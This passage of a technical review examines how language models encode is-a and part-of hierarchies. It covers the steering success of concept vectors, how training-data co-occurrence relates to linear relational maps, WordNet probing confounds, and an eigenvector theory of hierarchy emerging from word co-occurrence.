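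Sakata and colleagues also argue that the domains share an internal organization despite using different subspaces. They compared the shapes of the concept vectors' point clouds, using a method that tracks how points join into clusters and loops. The average distance between two hierarchies was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchy and a baseline such as nouns from movie reviews. But the concept vectors had passed through a low-rank inverse and an average, while the baseline nouns were raw activations, so the shared processing could account for some of the similarity between hierarchies.

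### Readable but hard to steer

The gap between accuracy and steering is widest in Qwen3 14B, as the results by domain show (accuracy / steering):

| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | .68 / .68 | .74 / .53 |
| Persons | .89 / .64 | .82 / .28 |
| Organizations | .93 / .57 | .85 / .58 |
| Organisms | .72 / .57 | .76 / .12 |
| Research topics | .52 / .33 | .51 / .24 |

For organisms, the vectors identify the right parent in 76% of cases in Qwen3 14B but steer the model in only 12%. Based on accuracy alone, the two models would have seemed about equally suitable for steering.

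The low figure for Qwen3 14B came from a test with multiple-choice questions. Steering worked more often when Sakata and colleagues repeated the test with plain sentences for the model to complete, such as "X is a". Average steering success rose from .56 to .80 in Llama 3.1 8B, and in Qwen3 14B the success rate of even the averaging vectors rose from .15 to .54 on organisms. These directions can therefore affect Qwen3 14B's output, and a failed edit may reflect how the model handles a particular kind of question.

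The layer matters at least as much. In Llama 3.1 8B, editing only layers 1 to 10 still gave a success rate of .40, compared with .04 for layers 12 to 21 and .002 for layers 21 to 30. By the middle of the stack, the model has probably copied the relevant information to later positions, so changing the child's token no longer affects the answer. The information can still be read from the child's token in those layers. Chanin and colleagues found a related trade-off, in which vectors estimated from earlier layers steered better but accuracy kept rising up to layer 19 of 32.

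Hernandez and colleagues had already seen the two measures diverge. Faithfulness and steering success had a correlation of 0.84 across relations when the layer and rank were chosen for steering, but the agreement was not as strong when they were chosen for faithfulness. They also gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo. The model then gave the true answer 2% of the time, but the linear map recovered it from the subject's activation 54% of the time, so the activation could still contain a fact that the output contradicted.

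Further training can also widen the gap between accuracy and steering success. In the chat versions of the two Llama models, accuracy was .04 to .05 lower than in the original versions, and steering success was .07 to .10 lower.

### Moving Tokyo to France

If a model stores "Tokyo is in Japan" as part of a hierarchy, changing the country should sometimes change the continent too. Sakata and colleagues edited only the direct parent and then asked about each ancestor separately. Replacing Japan with China should leave the region (Eastern Asia) and the continent (Asia) unchanged. Replacing it with France should change the region to Western Europe and the continent to Europe. Replacing it with Singapore should change the region but not the continent.

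A required change counted as successful if the new label became more probable than the old one. Where an ancestor should stay the same, it had to remain the most probable of all the options. These are the success rates for locations in Llama 3.1 8B:

| New country | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same region (China) | .42 change | .85 preserve | .85 preserve |
| Same continent (Singapore) | .32 change | .55 change | .85 preserve |
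| Another continent (France) | .30 change | .56 change | .63 change |

The preserve rates are weak evidence that the edits work, because an edit that does nothing also preserves the model's answers. Without an edit, the rates ranged from .59 to 1.00 across models and domains. The required changes are better evidence, since they rarely occur without an edit. In Llama 3.1 8B, the inverted map achieved 43% of them on average over all domains, levels and conditions, and the support vector machine achieved 28%.

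In 86% of failed edits, the model's top answer stayed the same. For example, it still placed Tokyo in Japan. Edits succeeded slightly more often for well-known names. The correlation between success and the Wikipedia page views of the child and its new parent was between 0.13 and 0.22, depending on the model.

The bottom row of the table also indicates that the higher changes do not always result from a change in the direct parent. Europe overtook Asia in 63% of cases, but France overtook Japan in only 30%, so in at least 33% of cases the continent changed and the country did not. If the model had first moved Tokyo to France and then inferred the continent, Europe should not have overtaken Asia more often than France overtook Japan. The gap is larger for organisms in Qwen3 14B, where the direct parent changed in 2% of cases and the next ancestor in 80%.

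Simple vector addition would explain this better. Suppose the vector for a country is the sum of a continent part, a region part and a part of its own, much as Park and colleagues propose for category vectors. Then France − Japan contains Europe − Asia, so adding it to "Tokyo" directly shifts the continent part toward Europe. In China − Japan, the shared continent and region parts cancel, so only the country should change. On this account, the vectors already encode the hierarchy, and a change need not propagate step by step from one level to the next. Sakata and colleagues say their results do not establish such propagation.

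The results also do not show that the edits install a consistent new hierarchy. The success rates come from separate questions about each ancestor, and the edits can have completely moved at most 30% of the places to another continent.

### Comparing part-of and is-a

The locations form a part-of hierarchy, and the organisms form an is-a hierarchy. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was similar for locations and organisms (.68 and .72), and locations were easier to steer (.68 and .57). With the plain-sentence prompts, which use "is part of" for locations and "is a" for organisms, the steering success rate was .84 for locations and .80 for organisms. The method therefore works for part-of relations as well as is-a relations.

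The comparison between locations and organisms doesn't show that models represent part-of relations as well as is-a relations in general, or that they use them more. The three other domains also use the is-a wording, and their steering rates in Llama 3.1 8B range from .33 to .64, a wider spread than the gap between locations and organisms. The domains also differ in the number of levels and parents and in how familiar the names are. Many links for persons and organizations connect an individual to a category, such as Toyota to automotive company, while the link from panther to carnivore connects a category to a broader one.

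Locations also cover only one kind of part-whole relation, in which each place has a single parent. That suits Chanin and colleagues' method, which assumes one object per subject, but a part such as "leg" can belong to many wholes. A better comparison would take both relations from the same domain, for instance by testing dog–mammal and paw–dog with words of similar frequency and the same number of possible answers.

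### Do properties follow the category?

Another way to test whether a model uses a category is to check what it infers from membership in that category. *TAXI* (2024), a benchmark for knowledge-editing methods, tests whether changing an entity's category in a model also changes the properties the model attributes to that entity. For example, if an edit reclassifies a dog as some other kind of thing, the model should also stop predicting that it barks.

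Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2025), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, object that tests like this assume that inference depends only on category membership. People are more willing to extend a new property of birds to robins than to penguins, although they know that both are birds. Rodriguez and colleagues tested models with invented properties. They told a model that birds are "daxable" and asked whether robins are daxable too. Half of the 4,032 pairs were true category pairs. The false ones included similar things, such as bird and bee, and dissimilar ones, such as bird and cabinet.

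The four models answered correctly for 79–90% of the pairs, so they were sensitive to membership. But their probability of answering yes also rose with similarity, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.68 when similarity was based on human judgments.

To find the part of the activations that controls the answer, the researchers then trained a rotation of the activation space to isolate a subspace, and copied the values in that subspace from one prompt into another. If the subspace encodes "the second thing is a kind of the first", copying the values from a bird–robin prompt into a bird–orchid prompt should change the answer from no to yes. The method worked best at the last token of the second noun, in layers 10 to 20 of the largest model. The property being asked about comes later in the prompt, so the subspace probably reflects the pair of nouns rather than a finished answer.

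The hard pairs in the table are category members with low similarity and non-members with high similarity:

| Model | Correct answers | Swaps that worked, all pairs | Swaps that worked, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | .79 | .80 | .63 |
| Mistral-7B | .80 | .83 | .65 |
| Llama-3-8B | .79 | .80 | .63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | .85 | .85 | .67 |

A subspace that encoded only membership should work equally well for penguins and robins. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded from the drop on the hard pairs that membership and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in the models' representations. The drop was much smaller, from .86–.90 to .81–.85, with a different measure of similarity based on word senses.

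The first two columns are almost identical, which suggests that the swap transfers the model's own judgment of a pair, including its mistakes. If the model is less confident that a penguin inherits what is true of birds, a perfect copy of that judgment will also do worse on penguins. The mixture is therefore in the information the model uses for these answers. A cleaner signal for membership could still exist elsewhere in the activations, where a probe might find it even though the model does not use it for this task.

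## Training-data frequency and density

Linear maps fit some relations far better than others, and edits to a concept's parent succeed slightly more often for well-known names. Both differences may depend partly on how much text about the words was in the training data. That would complicate every comparison between levels of a hierarchy, because "animal", "dog" and "poodle" are not equally common. The strongest evidence is about how often two related names occur together, and almost all of it comes from facts about countries, people and companies rather than from is-a chains.

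### Four quantities

The "amount of data" behind a concept can mean at least four things:

| Quantity | What one counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | Occurrences of one word | "poodle" |
| Co-occurrence | Passages that contain both of two related words | "poodle" and "dog" |
| Density of the hierarchy | Siblings or descendants of a concept | the other breeds next to poodle |
| Domain coverage | All text on the subject | text about dogs of any breed |

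A branch of WordNet that listed hundreds of obscure beetles would be dense, even though the training data would rarely mention them. A rare dog breed appears in little training text, but a model can still learn a good deal about it from text about other dogs.

Word frequency for a category can mean the frequency of its name or of its members. A probe for "dog" trained on the activations of "poodle" and "beagle" may never receive the word "dog" as input. In that case, the frequency of the members matters more than the frequency of the name. A probe trained on word pairs, such as poodle–dog, depends on both.

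### How frequency shapes a word's vector

*Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) tracks the vectors of single words through the training of Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B, comparing the distances between words at each checkpoint with those in the finished model. Frequent words settled into their final arrangement sooner. The most frequent words lost all trace of their random starting values, while less frequent words kept some. One reason is that a token's input vector gets a training signal only when that token appears in the text.

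As He and colleagues explain, each training step pulls the correct token's unembedding vector toward the current activation and pushes all the others away from it, so many of the vectors drift in shared directions. The vectors for rare words can therefore become similar for reasons unrelated to the words' meaning.

Papadimitriou and Prince also found that words of similar frequency moved closer together as training went on. This could help a probe that uses frequency to distinguish general words from specific ones. Their experiments covered only word frequency, not density.

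### Co-occurrence and linear maps

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the reason in the training text. They needed models whose training text is public, so they chose OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B, trained on the Dolma corpus, and GPT-J, trained on the Pile. They took 25 factual relations, with 10,488 different subjects and objects, from Hernandez and colleagues' dataset, but dropped landmark–continent from the analysis because 74% of its answers were Antarctica.

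For the OLMo models, the researchers could reconstruct the training batches exactly. They counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence, the fixed-length stretch of tokens that a model processes at once. Searching about two trillion tokens this way took about a day on 900 processors. For GPT-J, they had to use an existing index that counts co-occurrences within whole documents. Counting by document slightly overstates the counts because many documents are longer than a sequence, but the two methods agreed closely on the same OLMo data.

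They fitted a linear relational embedding for each relation from eight examples, including examples that the model got wrong. Their main measure of quality was causality, which is how often edits based on the embedding change the model's answer as intended, such as switching Miles Davis's instrument from "trumpet" to "guitar". They preferred it to faithfulness because an embedding can easily imitate an early checkpoint that gives the same answer for nearly every subject.

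Causality rose with the logarithm of the average co-occurrence count, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was lower for the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) and of the objects alone (0.59). If each correlation was computed from 24 relations in one model, a 95% interval around 0.82 runs from roughly 0.6 to 0.9, so the advantage of co-occurrence over word frequency is less certain than it appears from the correlations alone.

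The study also gives the count above which the average causality exceeded 0.9:

| Model | Average co-occurrences per subject–object pair |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

The abstract reverses the first two. The smallest model needed the most exposure, but three models are too few to establish an effect of model size.

Merullo and colleagues tested eight checkpoints of the OLMo models, from 41 billion to two trillion training tokens. A relation above the threshold was very likely to have a good map even at the first checkpoint, about 2% of the way through training. The quality of the map apparently depended on how often the pairs had appeared in the training data so far, regardless of the stage of training.

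The thresholds are averages, so a relation whose frequency is below the threshold can still have a good linear map. The abstract says that linear representations form "consistently (but not exclusively)" above the threshold, which fits the evidence better than the conclusion's claim that lower frequencies will not yield them.

A model can also complete a relation accurately without having a good linear map for it. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly in 84% of cases, but causality was 44%. Each star and its constellation co-occurred about 21 times on average in the whole corpus. Most other relations showed no gap this large. In the final model, accuracy and causality differed by 11 percentage points on average.

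### Predicting the counts from the model

If map quality reflects the training text, it should be possible to infer properties of a model's corpus from the model itself. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, a predictor that averages many decision trees, to estimate how often a name or a pair of names had occurred in the corpus. Its inputs were faithfulness, causality and related measures, along with the probability of the correct answer. They always tested it on a relation left out of the forest's training data.

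For objects in OLMo-7B, about 70% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. The typical error was a factor of about 8, compared with about 67 for a predictor that used only the model's answer probabilities and accuracy. They then fitted the predictor on one model and applied it to the other. The table shows the share of estimates within a factor of ten:

| Inputs | Objects, GPT-J | Objects, OLMo | Pairs, GPT-J | Pairs, OLMo |
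|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map measures | 65% | 49% | 76% | 68% |
| Answer probability and accuracy | 42% | 41% | 66% | 60% |
| Always guess the average | 31% | 41% | 57% | 67% |

The map measures help most with predicting object counts in GPT-J. For pairs in OLMo, they do no better than guessing the average, partly because the pair counts vary so little that the average is already a good guess. Individual estimates can be far off. Given the star Arcturus as the subject, the predictor estimated 974,550 occurrences of the constellation Boötes in the Pile, which has 2,817. Princess Diana occurs 27,094 times, but the predictor estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

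The regression shows that map quality helps predict frequency, but not that frequency produces good maps. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because testing one would require retraining models on altered text. Frequent pairs also differ from rare ones in other ways. A country has one of a limited set of currencies or languages, whereas almost every company has a different CEO, and the study did not adjust for the number of possible answers.

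### How far the result carries to hierarchies

None of the 24 relations is an is-a relation between two categories. Person–occupation comes closest, since it assigns individuals to a category. City–country, landmark–country and star–constellation are clearly part-whole relations in a broad sense. Singer–band could count as a fourth, if a singer is a member of a collection. Country–capital and country–largest city go from a whole to one particular part. Among five relations highlighted in the study, country–largest city had the best map in the final model and star–constellation had the worst.

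The data also do not pair any item with both its parent and its grandparent. Landmark–country and landmark–continent would have done this, but the researchers dropped landmark–continent. The study therefore cannot show whether frequency changes which of the two an item scores higher on.

An appendix adds eight common-sense relations, including one is-a relation, "object superclass". Across these eight, the correlation between co-occurrence and causality was 0.42, about half as strong as for the factual relations. Merullo and colleagues advise caution because co-occurrence is a worse proxy for how often a text states a common-sense relation. The same doubt applies to most of WordNet, because few writers state that a dog is a mammal, and a text that contains both words may not be stating that relation.

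Sakata and colleagues did edit chains, and they found a far weaker link between success and Wikipedia page views. Their figure is for individual edits, which are noisy, while the 0.82 compares whole relations after averaging, so the two results are compatible. Page views are also a rough substitute for counts in the training text.

### WordNet pairs by frequency, depth and density

Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (2021) came closer to the question about levels in *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models*, though with a non-linear classifier. They tested nine models, from Word2Vec, which has static vectors, to BERT, GPT-2 and T5. They took each concept's vector from a WordNet definition that mentions it, joined the vectors of two concepts and trained a small neural network to decide whether the second was a direct or indirect hypernym of the first.

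The pairs came from triples, such as poodle, its hypernym dog, and an unrelated concept such as tendency. Only one of the six ordered pairs in a triple is true. No concept appeared in both the training and test sets, and with random vectors the network did no better than chance. Its F1 score on the real vectors ranged from 0.77 to 0.84. The experimenters then broke the scores down by properties of the concepts:

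| Property | What happened to F1 |
|---|---|
| Depth | Fell for most models as concepts became more specific |
| Number of descendants | Rose |
| Word frequency | Fell for very frequent concepts, especially in static vectors, GPT-2 and T5 |
| Number of senses | Almost flat, except in static vectors |
| Number of siblings | Almost flat, except in static vectors |
| Steps between the two concepts | Fell with distance |

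Aspillaga and colleagues suggest that general concepts are easier because they appear more often and in more varied contexts, since a text about a chihuahua is also a text about an animal. However, very frequent concepts do worse in their own table, which conflicts with the frequency explanation, and they did not measure domain coverage. If "animal" is both general and frequent, the two trends imply opposite results for it, and a breakdown by one property at a time cannot show which trend is stronger.

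Depth is also confounded with distance. The ancestors of a concept 12 steps below the root are 6.5 steps away on average, compared with 2.5 for a concept four steps below it. A deep concept could therefore score lower simply because its ancestors are farther away. But general concepts also have distant descendants, so the net effect is hard to predict.

The sibling and descendant counts measure density directly. But the flat result for siblings is weak evidence that density doesn't matter, because the network rarely had to tell close relatives apart. The false pairs either reversed a true one or involved a concept from an unrelated part of WordNet. The network could succeed by detecting that two concepts share a topic and that the second is more general, regardless of how many siblings a concept like "poodle" had. Aspillaga and colleagues separately used the network's scores to rebuild a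 tree of 46 concepts, where close relatives do compete. The models captured the main categories there but missed the finer links.

The effects of rare names can be mistaken for a model's failure to represent a category. In one experiment, BERT's average F1 was 0.79 for animals but only 0.48 for taxonomic groups such as families and genera, and GPT-2's fell from 0.75 to 0.30. The researchers suspect that the sentences were misleading, because many would still make sense with another group's name in place of the original. Tokenization may also have lowered the scores. Models usually split rare Latin names into several pieces, and the researchers appear to have kept only the first. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its vector for the first piece contains no information about the rest of the name. T5, whose encoder processes text in both directions, scored 0.69.

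The total amount of training text made little difference. RoBERTa-large was trained on about ten times as much text as BERT-large, yet both scored 0.82. This comparison is only about corpus size, not how much of the text covers any one domain. The frequency counts came from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, rather than from each model's own training data.

### Basic-level words

Words probably don't become steadily rarer from the top of a hierarchy to the bottom. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and colleagues found that people shown a picture of a fruit tend to call it an apple, rather than a fruit or a Granny Smith. People also recognize things faster at this middle level, which Rosch called the basic level. "Dog" is at the basic level, between "animal" and "poodle".

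Hollink, Bilgin and van Ossenbruggen (2020), in *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?*, labeled 518 WordNet concepts for tools, fruit and musical instruments, and trained a classifier to pick out the basic-level ones. The most useful clue overall was a concept's depth in WordNet, followed by its word's frequency in Google's collection of books. Frequency therefore helps identify basic-level words, but this result doesn't establish that they are always the most frequent, an expectation that comes from the naming experiments.

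The basic level also lies at different depths in different branches. When Hollink and colleagues trained the classifier on two domains and tested it on the third, its agreement with the human labels was 0.27 to 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement improved a good deal when they measured features such as depth relative to each domain's average. A study that averages probe scores over everything eight steps below WordNet's root therefore mixes basic-level words with much rarer ones.

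### Unequal numbers of examples

Broad categories also give a probe more to learn from, and this alone can create a trend. Suppose a model represents three concepts equally strongly. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, every member's vector has a component of length 3 along its concept's direction, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension. Other words have only the noise. A simple probe averages the vectors of n training members and uses the result as its direction. The cosine between this estimate and the true direction is about

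3 / √(9 + 4,096/n).

With a threshold halfway between the two groups, the accuracy on new words depends heavily on n. The counts and frequencies here are invented:

| Concept | Relative frequency of the name | Training examples | Cosine | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 60 | 2,000 | 0.90 | 91% |
| dog | 100 | 200 | 0.55 | 80% |
| poodle | 2 | 20 | 0.21 | 62% |

A researcher might conclude that the model represents "animal" far more clearly than "poodle", although the example assumes that it represents both equally clearly. Word frequency could strengthen this apparent trend or hide it. If frequent words had cleaner vectors, "dog" would benefit most because it is the most frequent of these words, and the drop from "animal" to "dog" might disappear.

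Of the 35 WordNet categories that He and colleagues tested, only nouns for relations never became readable in Pythia-160M once they kept variants of a word on the same side of the train-test split. That category had just 24 tokens from 14 different words. It had seemed readable earlier because of variants such as capitalized forms, but 14 words are too few to show that the model lacks the category.

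How much such differences matter is visible in a study of ordinary facts. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, measured how well a linear probe could read 70 relations, such as place–continent, in 11 models. They then gave each answer an arbitrary new label (Europe might become "crab"), trained the model on the labels for some places and tested it on the others. The better the probe had read the original relation, the better the model generalized. To see whether something simpler explained this, they recalculated the correlation with other properties held constant:

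| Held constant | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.89 |
| Frequency of the subjects in Dolma | 0.88 |
| Number of training subjects | 0.86 |
| The model's accuracy on the original relation | 0.84 |
| Number of possible answers | 0.83 |
| All four | 0.77 |

Adjusting for frequency changed the result least, and the number of answers mattered more. Frequency may still be a problem for hierarchies, because the correlation concerns later learning and the counts covered only subjects, not co-occurrence. But the result suggests that researchers studying levels should consider category size at least as much as word frequency.

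### A matched comparison

To isolate the effect of level, a study could use the same items at every level. If the probes for dogs, mammals and animals all score the same poodles, beagles and terriers, item frequency cannot explain a difference between levels. Mehri and Schütze did something similar for six of their relations, which assign the same 300 towns to regions, languages, population bands and so on.

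The training sets also need to be matched so that each concept has the same number of positive examples, counted as distinct words rather than tokens, with a similar spread of frequencies and a similar number of tokens per word. For "animal", this means discarding most of the available examples. Reducing the vectors to fewer dimensions first also helps, because the noise term in the formula above grows with the number of dimensions. Mehri and Schütze reduced theirs to 16.

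A control could come from He and colleagues, who compared each WordNet category with random sets of tokens matched for frequency, length and several other properties. By step 1,000 of training, all 35 real categories were more readable than at least 95% of their matched sets. However, the categories are all at one broad level, and their frequencies come from a separate evaluation text instead of the training corpus. Applying the control at every level of a chain, with counts from an open corpus such as Dolma, would show how much of each probe's accuracy could be achieved by a probe for a meaningless category of the same size and frequency.

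Statistical adjustment is a cheaper alternative to matching. Suppose accuracy has a correlation of −0.5 with depth and 0.7 with frequency, and depth and frequency have a correlation of −0.6. The correlation between accuracy and depth with frequency held constant is then

(−0.5 − (−0.6 × 0.7)) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.7²)) ≈ −0.14,

so most of the apparent effect of depth was an effect of frequency. But this formula assumes straight-line relationships. If frequency peaks at the basic level, its correlation with depth can be near zero even though the two are closely related, and the adjustment would then remove almost nothing. Comparing words within narrow frequency bands avoids the problem.

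The effect of density should be tested separately by comparing concepts at the same level that have similar frequencies and equal training sets but different numbers of siblings. The false examples should include those siblings, which Aspillaga and colleagues left out. Measuring domain coverage would require another count, such as the number of passages that mention any descendant of "dog". Neither Merullo and colleagues nor Aspillaga and colleagues made such a count.

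Even a well-matched comparison relies on differences that already exist in the text. Training a small model from scratch would allow a stronger test. The experimenter could rearrange the training sentences so that "poodle" and "dog" occur together more often while each word's total count stays the same, then check whether the probe scores change.

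## Why co-occurrence alone can produce a hierarchy

Merullo and colleagues' counts link co-occurrence to good linear maps, but leave open why words that occur together should form a hierarchy. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) offers an explanation for is-a relations. If words that are close in WordNet also tend to be close in text, simple word vectors will separate broad categories along strong directions and narrow ones along weaker directions, even if nothing in the training refers to categories.

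### From word counts to vectors

The theory applies to word2vec, a method from 2013 that learns static vectors by distinguishing real pairs of neighboring words from random pairs. For every real pair, the training adds k random ones. The dot product of the two words' vectors serves as the log-odds that the pair is real, and counting gives its best possible value. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the share of neighboring pairs that consist of i and j. A random pair consists of the same two words with probability PᵢPⱼ, so the best dot product is

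log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ)) − log k.

Levy and Goldberg (2014) derived this result in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*. The first term is the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than their separate frequencies would predict. Two words that co-occur three times as often as chance have a PMI of log 3, or about 1.1, whether they are common or rare.

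A table of these values for a whole vocabulary has thousands of rows and columns, and word2vec's vectors have too few dimensions to reproduce it exactly. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out which approximation the training finds. They replaced the training objective with a polynomial approximation, gave each word one vector instead of two, and reduced the weight of frequent pairs. The dot products then approximate a slightly different table:

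Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)).

Like PMI, M is zero for words that co-occur exactly as often as chance predicts and positive for words that co-occur more often. Unlike PMI, it stays between −2 and 2. It is 1 for the pair that co-occurs three times as often as chance predicts.

An eigenvector of M is a list of numbers, one for each word, that M merely rescales: Mv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. The whole table is a sum of such patterns, each weighted by its eigenvalue. The best approximation with d dimensions keeps the d patterns with the largest eigenvalues, as long as these are positive, and gives word i the coordinates

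√λ₁ v₁(i), √λ₂ v₂(i), …, √λ_d v_d(i).

Karkada and colleagues tested this on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, using a 10,000-word vocabulary and 200-dimensional vectors. On a standard set of analogy questions, word2vec scored 68.0% and vectors computed directly from the eigenvectors of M scored 66.3%. Vectors computed the same way from the PMI table scored 8.4%. PMI falls toward minus infinity for pairs of words that almost never co-occur, so the 200-dimensional approximation uses most of its capacity to fit those pairs.

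### Co-occurrence and WordNet distance

Nava and Wyart assume that, apart from random scatter, M depends only on how many is-a links separate two words: Mᵢⱼ = f(distance between i and j), where f is positive and falls with distance. So "tree" should co-occur with "plant" more than with "organism", after correcting for how common each word is. Merullo and colleagues' frequency thresholds are raw counts, without this correction.

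To check the assumption, they counted nouns that occur within 16 nouns of each other in the English Wikipedia, with more weight for closer pairs. Average M fell roughly exponentially with distance, and they fitted the curve f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d). Converting its values back to co-occurrence shows how small the differences are:

| Steps apart | M on the fitted curve | Co-occurrence compared with chance |
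|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 1.8 times |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.2 times |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.05 times |

The decline also appeared among pairs whose closest common ancestor lay at the same depth, so how specific that ancestor was cannot fully explain it. But these are averages over many pairs. A typical pair of words three steps apart is barely associated, and the scatter around the average could easily be larger than the average.

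### The eigenvectors of a seven-word tree

Nava and Wyart illustrate the theory with a small tree. "Organism" is at the root, with "animal" and "plant" below it. Below "animal" are "bird" and "fish", and below "plant" are "flower" and "tree". Suppose that f(d) = 0.4^d, which gives simpler numbers than the fitted curve. M is then 1 for a word with itself, 0.4 for a parent and child, and 0.16 for words two steps apart. These are the eigenvectors with the four largest eigenvalues:

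| Word | λ = 2.18 | λ = 1.47 | λ = 0.84 | λ = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| organism | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| animal | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| bird | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0 |
| fish | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.71 | 0 |
| plant | 0.46 | −0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| flower | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.71 |
| tree | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.71 |

The pattern with eigenvalue 2.18 varies only with level. The one with 1.47 separates animals from plants, and the two with 0.84 separate bird from fish and flower from tree.

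Multiplying M by the bird–fish pattern confirms that it is an eigenvector. The row for "bird" gives 1 × 0.71 − 0.16 × 0.71 = 0.84 × 0.71. The row for any word other than bird and fish gives zero, because that word is equally far from both and their contributions cancel. The animal–plant pattern has a larger eigenvalue because more words contribute to it. In the row for "animal", bird and fish add 2 × 0.4 × 0.40 to the word's own 0.43, while the plant side subtracts only about 0.12. The total is 0.63, or 1.47 × 0.43.

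### The two theorems

The first theorem extends this result to complete binary trees of any depth. If M depends only on distance, one can choose its eigenvectors so that each takes one of two forms. A level pattern has the same value for all words at a given level. A split pattern belongs to one branching point and is zero outside the two branches below it. Within each branch, words at the same level share a value, and the corresponding words in the other branch have that value with the opposite sign.

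The second theorem concerns the order of the eigenvalues. If f is positive and falls with distance, the largest eigenvalue belongs to a level pattern in which all words have the same sign. For the splits, let λ(h) be the largest eigenvalue at a branching point with h levels below it. In a tree with L levels below the root,

λ(L) ≥ λ(L−1) ≥ … ≥ λ(1).

A broad split has an eigenvalue at least as large as any finer split's. The proof reduces each split to a small matrix with one row for every level below the branching point. In the example, the matrix for bird–fish has the single entry 0.84, and the matrix for animal–plant has the rows (0.84, 0.48) and (0.48, 1.11). The smaller matrix is the upper-left corner of the larger one, and the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is never smaller than that of such a corner.

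The ordering applies only to the strongest pattern at each branching point. The root of the seven-word tree has a second split pattern, which also contrasts "animal" with "bird" and "fish". This second pattern's eigenvalue is 0.48, lower than the 0.84 of the finer splits.

### The effect of density

Nava and Wyart extend the theorems to trees in which every branching point has the same number of children, which makes it possible to work out what density should do. Applying their formulas to trees with two levels below the root, again with f(d) = 0.4^d, gives:

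| Children per word | Eigenvalue of the root split | Eigenvalue of the lower splits | Dimensions the lower splits need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 0.84 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.66 | 0.84 | 6 |
| 10 | 2.77 | 0.84 | 90 |

A denser hierarchy strengthens the broad distinctions but leaves the fine ones, which need many more dimensions, as weak as before. This assumes that f stays the same when a word has more siblings, which may not be true of real text. Nava and Wyart did not test the effect of density.

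### Which distinctions disappear first

A model with fewer dimensions than words has to drop some patterns. If the vectors in the seven-word example keep only two dimensions, bird and fish are both at (0.44, 0.48), and flower and tree are both at (0.44, −0.48). A linear probe can still separate animals from plants perfectly, but no probe, even a nonlinear one, can tell a bird from a fish. Keeping two more dimensions restores both fine distinctions. Probes can therefore have low accuracy on narrow categories because the vectors have too few dimensions, even when the training text distinguishes the categories clearly.

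Fine distinctions are also more vulnerable to noise. A standard bound limits the sine of the angle by which a disturbance can tilt a pattern to the size of the disturbance divided by the gap to the nearest other eigenvalue. For the animal–plant pattern the gap is 0.63, so a disturbance of 0.1 tilts it by at most about nine degrees. The gap between the two finer splits and the next pattern, which has eigenvalue 0.78, is only 0.06. The same disturbance exceeds that gap, so the bound doesn't limit how far it can tilt them.

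M also doesn't show which word in a pair is more general because, like WordNet distance, it is the same in either order. In the example, only the level patterns indicate which is more general, and they describe each word separately. As in the slot problem, a probe could use them to guess that "animal" is more general than "bird" without having linked the two.

### Broad distinctions first

The eigenvalues also affect the order of learning. In Karkada and colleagues' simplified model, a pattern with eigenvalue λ reaches its full strength after a time of about

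(1/λ) × ln(λ/s²),

where s² is its small starting variance. If s² is 0.0001, the animal–plant pattern takes 6.5 units of time and the bird–fish pattern takes 10.8.

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) came to a similar conclusion earlier, without using text. It analyzed a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps that learns to predict the properties of items, such as that a canary can fly. When items inherit their properties down a tree, with occasional changes along the branches, broad distinctions explain more of the data than narrow ones, and the network learns them sooner. A network with a single layer of weights learns all the distinctions at about the same time.

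Between these stages, the network makes characteristic mistakes. It may predict for a while that a salmon can fly, because it has separated animals from plants but not yet birds from fish. Saxe and colleagues relate these mistakes to false beliefs that children hold without having seen evidence, such as that worms have bones.

They also found a threshold below which the network does not learn a category. In one example with 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, the network learns a category only if the number of items in it times the number of properties they share exceeds about 1,265. A category of 40 items with 40 shared properties exceeds this threshold, but one of 30 items with 30 shared properties does not.

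The broad-to-fine order has exceptions. Saxe and colleagues show that middle-level categories such as "bird" can have the strongest patterns if items from different categories at that level have negative similarity. This could help explain the advantage of basic-level words. Nava and Wyart's assumption that f is positive at every distance excludes this case. Orhan and colleagues did not find the broad-to-fine order in their analysis of animal categories.

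### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

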